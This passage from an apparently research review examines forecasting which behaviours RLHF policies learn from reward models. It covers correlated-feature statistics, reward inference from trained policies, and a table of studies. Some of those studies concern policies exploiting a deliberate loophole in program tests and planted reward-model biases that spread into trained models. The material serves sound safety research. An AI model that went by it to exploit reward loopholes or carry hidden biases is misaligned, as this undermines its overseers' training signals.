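Suppose the forecasts get the direction right for 28 of 40 features. If each feature were an independent coin toss, the probability of getting at least 28 right would be about 1%. But features often move together. When Bhalla and colleagues suppressed one kind of formatting, other kinds moved with it. If the 40 features form 8 groups that each move as one, and the forecasts are right for 6 groups, the probability of getting at least 6 right by luck is 14%.

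Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. With groups of m features and an average correlation of ρ within each group, n features carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Forty features in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 13. The researchers should define the groups before training, using responses from the starting policies or from older trained ones, because otherwise they could choose groups that flatter the forecasts.

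If a method is right three times out of four, a study needs about 23 independent groups of features to have an 80% chance of a convincing result. A result is convincing here if the method is right on at least 16 groups, which would happen by luck less than 5% of the time. Adding ten more formatting features would hardly help, but adding one each about tone, refusals and citing sources probably would.

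Researchers need repeated training runs to show that a forecast holds for one reward model and one starting policy. To show that the method works for reward models in general, they need many reward models, because 60 runs against two reward models give a sample size of only two.

### Inferring the reward from the trained policy

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting from a trained policy and asking what reward would explain it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, do this with a contrastive method. For each prompt they take one response from the trained policy and four from the starting policy, then train a new network R to identify the trained policy's response. The network's probability of choosing response i is

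exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R(x, yⱼ))

where the sum is over all five responses. The best possible R is log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a constant for each prompt. As in DPO, for a policy at its optimum this equals the real reward divided by β, apart from another such constant.

Beigi and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B policies trained against five known reward models. The inferred rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones, and ordered pairs of responses the same way 84% to 88% of the time. They then used the inferred rewards to train new policies from the same starting point, with the same PPO settings. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' answers to the original trained policies' answers 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

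In one comparison of methods, the retrained policy recovered about 94% of the original policy's gain in real reward. Its KL divergence from the original trained policy was 0.024, compared with 0.046 for the untouched starting policy, so by that measure retraining closed only about half of the distance. A policy that imitated the original's answers recovered 68% of the gain, but its divergence was 0.044, almost as high as the starting policy's. Comparing only rewards would not have revealed most of this difference in behaviour.

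The check can help explain why a forecast failed. If the real reward model favours bold text but the inferred reward doesn't, training didn't pass the preference on. If the inferred reward favours a feature that the real one ignores, the policy may have picked it up because it accompanied good answers. Beigi and colleagues compared the two rewards' overall scores but not how they treat individual features, which would be easy to test with edited pairs. The check can't replace a forecast, because it needs a trained policy and infers a reward to fit whatever that policy does. Their method for removing unwanted features also doesn't provide the causal test described above, because it continues training the already trained policy instead of starting again from the original one.

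### How existing studies compare

| Study | Main result | Forecast of behaviour from information before training | Reward | Repetition and controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Correlation of 0.79 for reward gains | Yes, including the direction of several misbehaviours | Learned scores mixed with rubrics and programmatic checks | 318 runs and several reward functions, but no sham edit |
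| Hamidieh and colleagues | Good approximations when older policies covered the new reward | Yes, for behaviours that the reward measured | Ordinary reward models in some experiments | A second run for some rewards, but no edited reward model |
| Bhalla and colleagues | R² of 0.9 across the dataset | Yes, for hundreds of feature clusters | None, because DPO learned from preference pairs | Changes to the training signal for some of the predicted habits |
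| Deng and colleagues | Average error of 11.3% in median onset | Yes, for one known exploit | Program tests with a deliberate loophole | Ten runs for each of eight recipes, but the same reward throughout |
| Shapira and colleagues | The sign of the reward gap matched the direction of change | Yes, direction only | Ordinary reward models, with best-of-N in place of training | One policy for selection, and no edited reward model |
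| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance affected the speed of training | No, they measured overall quality | Ordinary reward models | Six starting policies, with three runs for each reward model |
| OpenAI's goblin report | A personality reward favoured the habit | No, the diagnosis came afterwards | A reward designed for one personality | No matching run without the reward |
| Wang, Hao and colleagues | Planted biases spread in six of eight settings | No | A judge with a planted bonus | One starting policy, with control runs that had no bonus |
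| Chen and colleagues | A planted bias moved the policy only slightly | No | Reward models with a planted bias | 50 policies with the marked documents and 50 without, on each dataset |
| Marks and colleagues | Five biases spread without being rewarded | No | A simulated reward model | The five biases were held out of training |
| Lamparth and colleagues | A length penalty made policies overconfident | No | An ordinary reward model plus a penalty | One starting policy and four seeds, with unpenalised runs but no sham |

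The studies with the best controls did not make forecasts, and most of those that made real forecasts did not use an ordinary reward model on its own. A small experiment could combine forecasts with strong controls. At minimum, it would need one ordinary reward model, two starting policies, one value of β and about 23 separate groups of features, with the forecasts and baselines recorded in advance. With four seeds per starting policy, there would be 8 runs against the original reward model, 8 against a version with one feature edited, and 8 against a sham. If each run took the average GPU time in the data from Deng and colleagues, the 24 runs would take about 670 GPU-hours in total.

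With eight runs per condition and the variation between seeds assumed earlier, the study could reliably detect only changes in prevalence of about 9 percentage points or more, so the researchers should edit a feature for which they forecast a large effect. They could also save checkpoints during training and forecast each one, which would partly make up for having only one β. The minimal version could show that the method fails for this reward model, but not that it works for others.
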